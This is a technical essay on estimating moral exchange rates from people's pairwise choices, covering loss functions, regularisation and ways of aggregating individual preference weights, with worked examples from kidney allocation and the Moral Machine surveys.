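Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, derive the same results for classification in general. They point out that the hinge loss cannot recover probabilities, because many probabilities lead to the same score. A common remedy is to fit a logistic regression to the hinge scores. This gives more sensible probabilities, but it multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio in our example would still be 1.

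### Equally good predictions, different exchange rates

In the example, whichever loss function is used, the fitted weights favour the option with more of the feature in question. They always match 78.5% of the answers, which is the most any weights could match. Testing the fits on more comparisons of the same kind would not show one to be better than another.

Suppose the participant now chooses between one extra unit of feature 1 and two extra units of feature 2. Under the true weights, the first option has the higher utility, by 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. The logistic, probit and exponential fits also score it higher, but the squared-loss fit scores the options equally, and the hinge-loss fit scores the second option higher by one point. Ge and colleagues describe the same gap between prediction error and weight error, but here the loss function causes it.

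Experiments that judge losses by performance alone can miss this problem. When Tang and colleagues tuned the strength of training for each of their losses, the losses performed about equally well on a text-summarisation task. In a simulation in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025), estimators based on the logistic, squared, hinge and exponential losses were also about equally accurate. But the simulated preferences contained no noise, and the estimators also learned from ordinary samples of the data, so the result is little evidence of how the losses compare when a model learns only from noisy comparisons.

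Including trade-offs in the survey makes the hinge and 0-1 losses more useful. Suppose the researcher adds two types of comparison, one between one unit of feature 1 and two units of feature 2, and the other between one unit of feature 1 and three units of feature 2. The participant chooses feature 1 about 60% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. If all four types are equally common, the ratio of the weights under the hinge loss rises from 1 to 2. The 0-1 loss now restricts the ratio to between 2 and 3, since any other ratio would predict the minority choice in one of the new types.

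### When the squared loss is safe

The squared loss is convenient because the best weights have a simple formula. It gives the right exchange rate if choice probabilities rise in a straight line with one option's lead in utility, as they would if the noise were uniformly distributed. The logistic curve is also nearly straight close to an even split, so the squared loss is nearly right when the leads are small. With true weights of 0.20 and 0.08 instead of 2.0 and 0.8, it would give an exchange rate of 2.49, compared with the true rate of 2.5.

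The squared loss can also work when choices are far from even. *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model* (2018) explains that least squares recovers the right ratios if the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution, even though a straight line fits the responses badly. Fitting a line to the curved responses then shrinks every weight by the same factor. For example, if two feature differences are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the squared loss turns true weights of 2.0 and 0.8 into about 0.58 and 0.23, and the ratio is still 2.5. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, propose examining whether the features are distributed symmetrically as part of checking a regression.

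Moral surveys rarely have this symmetry, because most of their features take only a few values. Without it, the squared loss has the further problem of penalising weights that favour the chosen option by more than 1. A lead of 3 for the chosen option gives a loss of (1 − 3)² = 4, the same as a lead of 1 for the rejected option.

Suppose that half of the comparisons on feature 1 now involve a difference of three units instead of one. The participant's views haven't changed, and she chooses the better option in these easier comparisons 99.7% of the time. Under the squared loss, a weight of 0.76 would fit the one-unit comparisons and 0.33 would fit the three-unit ones. The fitted weight falls to 0.37, slightly below the 0.38 on feature 2, even though feature 1 matters two and a half times as much to her. The logistic loss still gives feature 1 a weight of 1.99.

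The *squared hinge* loss, max(0, 1 − v)², avoids most of this because it is zero for leads above 1. It gives 0.74 for feature 1 in the same survey. *Non-convex Regularizations for Feature Selection in Ranking With Sparse SVM* (2015) applies this loss to feature differences to learn how to rank documents. With the squared hinge, the ratio in our example is still about 2 rather than 2.5, because the loss is the same as the squared loss for leads below 1.

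Squared-loss scores can also imply impossible probabilities. To turn a score difference back into a probability, we add 1 and divide by 2. In the original example, an option with one more unit of each feature scores 0.76 + 0.38 = 1.14 higher, which implies that people choose it 107% of the time. Mey and Loog conclude that the squared loss is not a particularly good choice for estimating probabilities.

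### How much a careless answer matters

People sometimes click the wrong button or misread a question. How much these mistakes affect the weights depends on the slope of the loss, meaning how much the penalty falls for a small increase in v. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares five losses by their slopes. The table adds the probit loss and gives each loss's slope for an answer that contradicts a lead of 3, for a tie, and for an answer that agrees with a lead of 3.

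| Loss | Contradicts a lead of 3 | Tie | Agrees with a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Probit | 3.28 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Exponential | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Squared | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Squared hinge | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The overall scale of each loss is arbitrary, so it's best to compare numbers within a row. A surprising answer has about twice as much influence as a tie under the logistic loss, four times as much under the probit loss and twenty times as much under the exponential loss. The exponential loss is therefore a poor choice for answers from hurried online participants, even though it gave the right ratio in the example.

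Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^v)², which earlier work found robust to outliers. Its slope shrinks when an answer strongly contradicts the weights. Like the logistic loss, it recovers the log-odds with enough data, but it is not convex, so a fitting algorithm can get stuck at weights that are not the best.

### People who never contradict themselves

Suppose a participant always chooses the option with more of either feature. The logistic penalty on each answer is 0.313 if the weight is 1, 0.0067 if it is 5 and 0.000045 if it is 10. The penalty keeps falling as the weight grows but never reaches zero, so no weight fits best.

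*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that whenever some set of weights reproduces every pairwise judgement, fitting by gradient descent with the logistic, probit or exponential loss makes the weights grow without limit. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

This can happen even if the participant has no consistent views. A typical Moral Machine visitor gave fewer answers than the model has weights. If that visitor's feature differences are linearly independent, then for any pattern of answers, including one produced by flipping a coin, there is a set of weights that reproduces it.

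Soudry and colleagues show that under the logistic and exponential losses, gradient descent makes the weights grow forever, but their ratios approach those of the *maximum-margin* solution. Among all weights with the same sum of squares, this solution maximises the smallest lead of any chosen option. Convergence is very slow. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so a million steps only about halve the error left after a thousand. A different algorithm can also converge to different ratios. In an unpenalised fit, the reported exchange rate may therefore depend on which software the researcher used and when it stopped.

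Predicted probabilities can converge even when the weights do not. *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation* (2015) proves that fitting with losses such as the logistic and exponential leads to a unique model of the probabilities. For the participant above, the predicted chance of choosing the better option approaches 100%.

### What a penalty on large weights does

Researchers usually keep weights finite through *regularisation*, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values.

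For a perfectly consistent participant, the penalty alone determines the size of the weights. If we add 0.025 times the sum of the squared weights to the average logistic loss, the participant who always chooses more of either feature gets a weight of 1.63 on both. With a penalty ten times weaker, she gets 3.36. We can't infer from either number how strongly she feels. The equal weights also don't mean that she cares equally about the two features, because we can't tell from her answers which one she would give up.

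Penalties also change the ratios for people who do contradict themselves. In the original example, the stronger penalty reduces the logistic weights from 1.99 and 0.80 to 1.17 and 0.55, and their ratio from 2.49 to 2.12. As the penalty grows, the ratio approaches 2.00. All the losses except 0-1 are close to a straight line near zero, so when the penalty makes the weights small enough, the weights are proportional to 2p − 1, as under the squared loss. A strong penalty therefore raises the hinge ratio from 1 to 2.

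If the researcher adds a fixed penalty to the total loss instead of the average loss, the penalty has less influence as the number of answers grows. It then distorts the weights more for people who answered fewer questions, and this distortion could look like a real difference in their views.

When the answers don't determine the exchange rate between life-years and waiting time, even a tiny penalty on the weights can determine it. For example, if a participant chooses a kidney patient with 10 more life-years and one more year of waiting than the alternative, and then another with 20 more life-years and one year less of waiting, any rate between 0 and 20 life-years per year of waiting fits both answers. Rosset and others showed that vanishingly small L1 and L2 penalties lead to different maximum-margin solutions, as Soudry and colleagues report.

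| Penalty | How life-years are recorded | Life-years per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny L2 | in units of five years | 2.5 |
| Tiny L2 | in single years | 0.1 |
| Tiny L1 | either way | 0 |

An L2 penalty makes exchange rates depend on the units. If life-years are recorded in single years rather than a larger unit, the same concern has a smaller weight and is penalised less. Putting the features on a common scale doesn't solve this, because that scale is arbitrary too. It is safest to repeat the fit with several penalties and scales, and to report a range if the exchange rate changes a lot. For the participant above, the exchange rate is somewhere between 0 and 20.

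### The closest logistic model

So far we have assumed that some set of weights could describe the participant. Pukdee and colleagues prove what the logistic loss finds when none can. For each comparison, let p be the true share of people who choose the first option and q the probability that the fitted model predicts. Apart from a constant multiplier, which doesn't affect the best weights, their theorem is that

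average logistic loss = constant + average of KL(p‖q)

where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is the share of people who choose one option in a comparison and q is the model's predicted probability of that choice, the expected logistic loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This equals KL(p‖q) plus a term that depends only on p, which doesn't change with the weights. Minimising the expected logistic loss therefore minimises the average divergence across comparisons. If some weights match every share exactly, the minimum divergence is zero and the fitted probabilities equal the shares. Statisticians describe the result as a projection of people's choice probabilities onto the model.

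Errors of the same size can produce different KL divergences. Predicting 59% when the true share is 50% gives a divergence of 0.016, whereas predicting 99% when it is 90% gives 0.144, about nine times as much. The logistic loss therefore penalises misplaced confidence most heavily. Mey and Loog explain that a suitable loss leads to the best approximation under its own Bregman divergence, a family of measures that includes KL. For the squared loss, this is the squared difference between the probabilities, so those two errors would count the same.

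The average is over the comparisons that the researcher asked, which matters when no weights can match every choice share. Suppose that every option in the example is compared with one that has neither feature, and add an option with one unit of both. The logistic weights of 1.99 and 0.80 predict that people will choose the new option 94% of the time. If they choose it only 80% of the time, perhaps because they see feature 2 as a drawback in someone who already has feature 1, no pair of weights can match both this share and the two for the single-feature options.

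| How often the researcher asks about the option with both features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.99 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| As often as each of the others | 1.44 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Eight times as often as each of the others | 1.18 | 0.30 | 3.9 |

The participants' views are the same in all three rows, and more answers would not bring the ratios closer together. In work on AI models, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly proves that when no Bradley–Terry model can capture people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on how the researchers sampled the options.

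Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data, using a small neural network instead of a linear formula to produce the scores. They created two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, which could represent the first set but not the second. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores had moved towards that model's scores in both cases. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points for the second set, compared with 2.8 for the first. Weights can therefore be stable in a large sample even if the model doesn't describe how people choose.

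### When a Bradley–Terry model can represent the data

A Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of choices exactly if it is possible to give each option a positive number h such that

odds of choosing A over B = h(A)/h(B)

for every pair that people compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and the score of each option is then the logarithm of its h.

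Under the logistic model, odds must multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they must choose A over C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If only 70% choose A over C, no scores can match all three comparisons, whatever features the researcher records. The model also can't exactly match a perfectly consistent person, because her odds are infinite. It can only get closer to her choices as the scores grow without limit.

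A linear model has to meet a stricter condition, because its scores must also be weighted sums of the features. In the last example, Bradley–Terry scores of 0 for the option with neither feature, 1.99 and 0.80 for the options with one, and 1.39 for the option with both would reproduce all the shares exactly. A linear model cannot produce these scores, because the option with both features would have to score 1.99 + 0.80 = 2.79. The features cause this misfit, so changing the loss would not correct it.

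Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to the process that generates the data. If that process draws the preferred and rejected options independently, a Bradley–Terry model can always represent the preferences. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it wins to how often it loses. They warn that independence fails badly when, for example, someone creates the preferred chatbot response by editing the rejected one.

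Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for a Bradley–Terry model to fit the choices perfectly, but it isn't necessary. Freedman and colleagues never compared a patient profile with itself, so the winners and losers in their data cannot be independent, but the model might still fit perfectly. The second half of the theorem covers such cases, since any preferences the model can represent could also have come from another dataset where winners and losers are independent. For moral surveys with a small set of fixed options, it is more direct to check whether the odds multiply, meaning that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C.

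### Which loss suits which aim

The logistic loss is a sensible default for reporting exchange rates if the comparisons vary enough to identify the weights. Fitting the probit model to the same answers is a useful check. The two models gave ratios of 2.49 and 2.37 in the example, and a much larger gap would suggest that the estimate relies heavily on the assumed shape of the noise. Any penalty should be as weak as the data allow.

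If the weights only have to predict choices, as in a program that breaks ties between patients, the researcher can try several losses and keep the one that does best on held-out judgements. Those judgements should include the trade-offs that the program will face, because the hinge loss passed every test in the first survey but failed on the first real trade-off. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) conjectures that, among convex losses that recover probabilities, no single one is the best substitute for the 0-1 loss, so there is little reason to expect the same loss to do best on every dataset.

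The squared loss is reasonable for a quick first look when most choices are close to even or the feature differences are roughly normal. The logistic loss is better when the weights will affect real decisions, because it avoids the distortion from easy questions and takes little more computation. If the answers come from many people, the choice of loss is also partly political, because *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats each loss as a kind of voting rule.

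## Combining many people's weights into one set

Researchers can fit one model to everyone's pooled judgements, average the individual weights, take a vote among individual models, or fit everyone together in a model that allows people to differ. These four procedures give similar results when people largely agree, but they resolve disagreements differently.

### One fit for everyone

To choose the attributes for their pooled fit, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 online participants to each name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health-related behaviour such as drug use received 53 and 5, and general health received 44 and 9. The next attribute, having dependents, received only 18 mentions in favour, so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had given age as an example,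 which probably raised its count.

A new group then compared patients who differed in these attributes, giving 8,092 answers. The researchers fitted two Bradley–Terry models to all of these answers. The first had a separate score for each of the eight patient profiles, and the second calculated each profile's score from three attribute weights.

| Patient | Separate score for each profile | Score from three weights |
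|---|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| Young, light drinker, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Young, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Old, light drinker, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Old, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

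The published table appears to print the second set of scores beside the wrong profiles. Its rows are ordered by popularity, but the second set of scores only makes sense when ordered by profile number, as arranged here. In that order, the score of a patient with two disadvantages is exactly the product of the scores for each disadvantage alone, as the model requires.

These scores are the Bradley–Terry strengths, so their logarithms give the weights. Being 30 rather than 70 has a weight of 2.42, light rather than heavy drinking 2.03, and having no history of skin cancer 1.23. The two models rank all eight profiles in the same order, so the linear model loses little for these patients.

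Freedman and colleagues tested how the scores would affect a kidney exchange, rather than how well they predict new choices. In 20 simulations of five years each, the exchange matched about 61.7% of patient–donor pairs with or without the scores. But when the scores broke ties, the exchange matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Almost all the effect fell on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, made very little difference, so a pooled fit used to break these ties mainly has to get the order right.

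### How pooling makes disagreement look like low importance

A pooled fit can get the order wrong when people disagree more about one feature than another. Suppose half of a community puts a weight of 4 on feature 1 and the other half puts 0 on it, while everyone puts a weight of 2 on feature 2. The average weight is then 2 on both features. A researcher asks only about options that differ by one unit in a single feature, then fits one logistic model to all the answers.

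On feature 2, each person chooses the option with more of it 88.1% of the time, and the fit correctly returns a weight of 2. On feature 1, half the people choose the option with more of it 98.2% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Together they choose it 74.1% of the time, so the fitted weight is ln(0.741/0.259) = 1.05. Feature 1 therefore seems to matter only about half as much as feature 2.

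The bias comes from the curve that turns leads into probabilities. If everyone had a weight of 2 on feature 1, they would choose the option with more of it 88% of the time. A weight of 4 raises that figure by only 10 percentage points, while a weight of 0 lowers it by 38, so people's stronger views have little effect on the total.

Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the bias, and more consistent answers make it worse. In the table, everyone's choice precision is multiplied by the same factor, which leaves their exchange rates unchanged.

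| Choice precision | Average of individual weights | Pooled fit | Pooled weight on feature 1 relative to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the original | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Original | 2 and 2 | 1.05 and 2.00 | 0.53 |
| Twice the original | 4 and 4 | 1.10 and 4.00 | 0.27 |

When the answers are noisy, all the choice shares stay near 50%, where the logistic curve is almost straight, so pooling does little harm. When people answer consistently, the share on feature 1 cannot exceed 75%, which limits its weight to ln 3, or about 1.10, while the weight on feature 2 has no such limit.

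This can change decisions. Suppose one option has one unit of feature 1 and a second has 0.6 units of feature 2. The first option scores higher under the average weights (2 against 1.2), but the second scores higher under the original pooled fit (1.2 against 1.05). In some cases a pooled fit even contradicts a preference that everyone shares.

Including direct trade-offs in the comparisons reduces the problem. If a third of the comparisons set one unit of feature 1 against one unit of feature 2, the community splits evenly on them, and the pooled weights become 1.35 and 1.57. No single set of weights then matches all three choice shares, so the result depends on how often the researcher asks each type of question.

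### What is lost when nobody records who answered

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the data are anonymous and everyone's answers count equally, at most one set of weights can reproduce the community's choice shares, whichever comparisons the researcher emphasises. In the original example, that set is 1.05 and 2, but no set reproduces the shares once the survey includes trade-offs.

If the researcher knows who gave each answer, a logistic fit can reach any weighted average of the individual weights. To get the example's average weights of 2 on both features, the fit needs a share of 88.1% on feature 1. The researcher can get this share by giving 79% of the influence on those comparisons to the people with a weight of 4 and 21% to the people with a weight of 0, since 0.79 × 98.2% + 0.21 × 50% is about 88.1%. On feature 2, everyone can keep equal influence.

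The proof works the same way. For each comparison, an average of people's leads lies between the smallest and largest individual leads, so some mixture of people produces exactly the required share. Averaging the individual weights directly would be simpler in practice, but neither method is possible with anonymous answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a program that makes decisions at random, using the probabilities from the pooled fit. They show that if later cases have the same mix as the survey, everyone gains or loses as much on average as they would if the program drew a participant at random for each case and followed that person's answer. A pooled fit therefore resembles a lottery over participants more than a calculation of what would benefit the community most.

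To see how much utility such a lottery could lose, they simulated one in which each randomly drawn participant always chose their preferred option. They compared its total utility with the highest total that any set of weights could achieve.

| Data | Average gap between majority and minority | Utility lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
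| 412 Food Rescue | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A gap of 0.41 means that a typical comparison splits people about 70 to 30. The lottery loses more when people are more divided, because it is more likely to draw someone whom most others disagree with. In theory the loss could be almost total, if a few people had very strong preferences that nearly everyone else weakly opposed. But the loss is calculated by adding up utilities from each person's fitted weights, so a very consistent participant also counts as someone with a great deal at stake.

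### Fitting each person, then averaging

Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the pooling bias by fitting a probit model to each Moral Machine visitor and averaging the 1.3 million sets of weights. They wanted a summary that reproduced the community's whole distribution of rankings, but found no straightforward way to compute one. Instead, they looked for weights that score every option as close as possible to its average score across people. With linear utilities, the average weights give each option exactly that average score.

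The summary model also makes decisions fast. A car whose brakes have failed has time to calculate one weighted sum for each option, but not to run a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost any standard voting rule, applied to the rankings implied by the summary model, would select the option with the highest score. The choice of voting rule therefore matters little once the weights have been averaged, although it may matter a lot if the individual models vote separately.

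They tested the fitting step on 20 simulated people, using options with ten features. Each test case put five options to a vote, once using the people's true weights and once using the fitted ones. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per person and in 92.4% after 100. In a separate test that used only the true weights, replacing the individual models with their average gave the same winner in up to 93.9% of cases.

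On the real Moral Machine data, the average weights and a vote among the individual models agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. But both methods used the same fitted models, so errors in those models would affect both. Nobody knows what the visitors would have chosen in the test cases. The typical visitor gave only about 14 answers, fewer than half as many as the simulation needed to reach 84.3%.

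### Putting people on a common scale

To average people's weights, a researcher must decide how to compare one person's weights with another's. Suppose one person has weights of 4 and 1 on two features, and another has weights of 0.5 and 2. The raw averages are 2.25 and 1.5, so feature 1 counts 1.5 times as much as feature 2. If the researcher first scales each person's weights to sum to 1, they become 0.8 and 0.2 for the first person and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second, and both features average 0.5.

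| Treatment | First person | Second person | Average | Feature 1 relative to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 4, 1 | 0.5, 2 | 2.25, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Raw weights, second person four times as consistent | 4, 1 | 2, 8 | 3, 4.5 | 0.67 |
| Scaled to sum to 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Scaled to sum to 1, feature 1 recorded in tenths of a unit | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.155, 0.845 | 1.8 |

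The raw average assumes that everyone answers with the same amount of noise, so that larger weights reflect stronger concerns. If they don't, careful participants get more influence than hasty ones. In the second row of the table, the second person has the same opinions as before but answers four times as consistently, which switches the community's priority to feature 2.

If a participant never contradicts herself, her influence on a raw average depends on the strength of the penalty on large weights. In the earlier example, making the penalty ten times weaker would double her influence.

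Scaling instead treats everyone's concerns as equally strong, and its result depends on the features' units. In the last row, recording feature 1 in tenths of a unit turns the tie into a ratio of 1.8 to 1, after converting back to whole units. The raw average avoids this problem because changing a feature's units multiplies everyone's weight on it by the same factor.

A researcher who wants to give people equal influence can avoid the dependence on units by putting people's leads, rather than their weights, on a common scale. The researcher chooses a set of realistic cases and divides each person's weights by the typical size of their lead in those cases. The result still depends on the choice of cases, but people can at least discuss whether that choice is reasonable.

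Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that if a society's preferences meet certain standards of rationality, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, those preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count, so it doesn't settle whether to scale people's weights before averaging them. The most transparent approach is to report the average both with and without scaling, and to treat any large difference between the two as an ethical question that more data of the same kind can't answer.

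### Borrowing strength from the group

Individual fits are unreliable when each person gives only a few answers. A *hierarchical model* deals with this by estimating everyone's weights together, on the assumption that they come from a common distribution. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied one to the Moral Machine data. They assume that

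wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for person i, w_group is the group's average, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. The model uses a logistic function to predict each person's choices. It starts with broad assumptions about w_group and Σ, and updates them along with each person's weights as answers come in.

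For example, suppose a group's weights on some feature have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. One person's own answers give an estimate of 3, with a standard error of 1. The two sources are equally precise, so the model estimates that person's weight as 2. If further answers reduce the standard error to 0.5, the person's own data count for four times as much as the group's, and the estimate rises to (1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6. Someone who has answered no questions about the feature gets the group average.

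The matrix Σ lets an answer about one feature help estimate the weight on another. Kim and colleagues suggest that a culture that values infants highly is also likely to value pregnant women highly. If the two weights have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, learning that someone's weight on infants is 1 above average raises the best guess of their weight on pregnant women by 0.8.

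Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 people sampled from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors. They used each person's first eight answers to fit the model and the next five to test it. They compared it with three other models. The first used the same weights on individual character types for everyone, the second used the same weights on broader traits such as age for everyone, and the third used separate weights for each person, with no information from the group.

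The paper gives the accuracies as curves rather than numbers. The hierarchical model and both sets of shared weights improved steadily as the group grew. The separate fits did not improve, because one person's answers had no effect on anyone else's estimates. Kim and colleagues interpret the gaps between the curves as gains from accounting for individual differences and from using group information.

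A hierarchical model also estimates the community's average without treating disagreement as noise, so it avoids the main bias of pooling. But it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution puts most people near the average, whereas the community in the pooling example has two camps with nobody in between. With only eight answers each, the model would pull members of both camps towards a middle position that none of them holds. This pull may improve its predictions overall while understating the views of a small minority.

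### Letting the fitted models vote

In WeBuildAI, the system that Lee and colleagues built for 412 Food Rescue, each participant's model ranks the organisations that could receive a donation. The *Borda count* then turns the rankings into points. With m organisations, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. The organisation with the most points in total ranks first overall.

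Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the project, describe the participants' answers as exceptionally thoughtful. In a later refit by Wojtowicz and colleagues, individual linear models predicted 79.5% of held-out judgements. That figure does not measure how well the Borda count combines the models.

Voting removes the problem of scaling, because multiplying all of a person's weights by ten leaves their ranking of the options unchanged. But it discards information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 40 people give features 1 and 2 weights of 3 and 1, and 60 people give them weights of 1 and 2. Option A has one unit of feature 1, and option B has one unit of feature 2. The average weights are 1.8 and 1.6, so averaging selects A, but in a vote B wins by 60 to 40.

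Suppose there is also an option C, with 0.9 units of feature 1, which everyone considers slightly worse than A. The 40 people rank the options A, C, B, and the 60 people rank them B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A gets 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 points, B gets 120 and C gets 40. Adding C changes the winner from B to A, even though nobody ranks C first.

A single set of weights can't produce such reversals, because an option's score does not depend on the alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a matching result for the Borda count applied to their summary model. This consistency may help a program that has to explain its decisions, but a vote may work better for one that has to be fair to people with very different levels of certainty.

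Voting also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that participants in a pooled logistic fit can gain by answering as though all their weights were larger than they are. Exaggeration has a similar effect on a raw average. In a majority vote between two options, people can't do better than voting for the one they prefer.

### How many people, and how many answers from each

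Even if each participant's weights are known exactly, the average in a sample will differ from the average in the whole community. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the expected error in the sample's average and the utility lost by acting on it both shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of people. In the pooling example, the weights on feature 1 are 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.46 with 19 people, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 400.

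With 1.3 million people it would be less than 0.002, but the result holds only if participants are a random sample of the community. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, and recruiting more people the same way would not make the sample more representative. The calculation also leaves out errors in the individual fits. Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not correct for a penalty that shrinks everyone's weights.

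A researcher with a limited number of questions has to decide whether to spread them over many people or ask a few people many questions each. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, if the researcher can sample enough people and construct any comparison. The paper assumes that the squares of each person's weights sum to 1.

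A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose each person answers one comparison whose feature difference points in a random direction, and we record that difference, reversing its sign if they choose the second option. For a person with weights w, the sideways parts of these records cancel out on average, because every direction has a mirror image on the other side of w that would receive the same answer. The average record therefore points along w and, with two features, has length 2/π, or about 0.64. Averaging the records over everyone and dividing by 0.64 gives the community's average weights, even though no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it.

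This does not contradict the result of Wojtowicz and colleagues that anonymous data cannot yield the average, because their result covers people whose weights differ in size and a researcher who uses a logistic fit. Here all the weights have the same length and the directions are evenly spread, so everyone's weights shrink by the same factor. The method also builds in a choice of scale. In the pooling example, the two camps' weights become (0.89, 0.45) and (0, 1) after scaling. The method would give their average, (0.45, 0.72), which favours feature 2, although the unscaled weights have the same average on both features.

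One comparison per person cannot reveal how much people disagree. The slides for *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* illustrate this with two populations that both split evenly on every question. For example, suppose half the people in one town have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while in another town half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). One more unit of feature 1 benefits half of the first town, harms the other half by the same amount, and makes no difference to anyone in the second. The average effect is zero in both towns, but people are affected unequally only in the first, which matters to anyone who cares about inequality.

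The researcher can distinguish the towns by asking each person a second question. Both questions offer an option with one more unit of feature 1, but the first option also has 0.1 more units of feature 2, and the second has 0.1 fewer. In the first town, each person accepts both options or rejects both, while in the second, each person accepts one and rejects the other. Half of each town still accepts each option, so this only works if the dataset records which answers came from the same person.

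The paper proves that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the entire distribution of weights. One comparison is enough if people respond only when they strongly prefer one option. The researcher can then choose options by, for instance, their average utility minus a penalty for variation between people.

Estimating finer details of the distribution may still require an impractical number of participants. According to the slides, if each person makes two comparisons, the number of participants needed to estimate the spread of views grows in proportion to the number of features, d, but the number needed to measure how lopsided the distribution is grows roughly as d¹¹. With a third comparison per person, the latter number also grows in proportion to d. Asking each participant a few more questions can therefore help far more than recruiting a few thousand more participants.

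### Proportional rules

An accurate average can still be unfair to a minority, because the same people may lose repeatedly. Suppose 60% of a community has weights (1, 0) and 40% has weights (−1, 0). The average is (0.2, 0), which ranks every pair of options as the majority does, so the minority never gets its way. *The End Justifies the Mean* argues that a group that makes up 40% of the community should agree with at least 40% of the rankings in the long run.

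The paper proposes the *angular mean*, which treats each person's weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. It proves that this gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement if the options are spread evenly in all directions. In that case, two sets of weights at an angle of θ degrees agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of all pairs.

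If 60% of people share one direction and 40% share another, the angular mean lies 40% of the way from the majority's direction to the minority's. The table compares it with the ordinary average.

| Angle between the groups | Ordinary average: majority and minority agreement | Angular mean: majority and minority agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 81% and 69% | 80% and 70% |
| 150° | 79% and 38% | 67% and 50% |
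| 180° | 100% and 0% | 60% and 40% |

The two rules hardly differ until the groups strongly oppose each other. When the groups are exactly opposed, the angular mean achieves proportionality largely because the program decides many cases on feature 2, which nobody in the community cares about. The angular mean's direction is 72° from the majority's, which corresponds to weights of about (0.31, 0.95), so feature 2 gets about three times as much weight as feature 1. A lottery between the groups would give each the same share of agreement and be easier to explain.

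The choice of rule made almost no difference on real data. *The End Justifies the Mean* compared five rules on 412 Food Rescue, kidney and Moral Machine data, and the ordinary and angular means were never more than 1.2° apart. With either mean, the participant who agreed least with the collective ranking agreed with it on about 58% of pairs in the food data, 33% in the kidney data and 81% in the Moral Machine data.

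The researchers then kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement in each dataset. In the kidney data, the ordinary average failed the standard of proportionality and the angular mean passed it. But with 404 participants, each person's proportional share is only about 0.25%. The lowest agreement for any participant was less than 0.1% under the ordinary average and about 0.8% under the angular mean, so the angular mean passed even though it disagreed with one participant almost every time.

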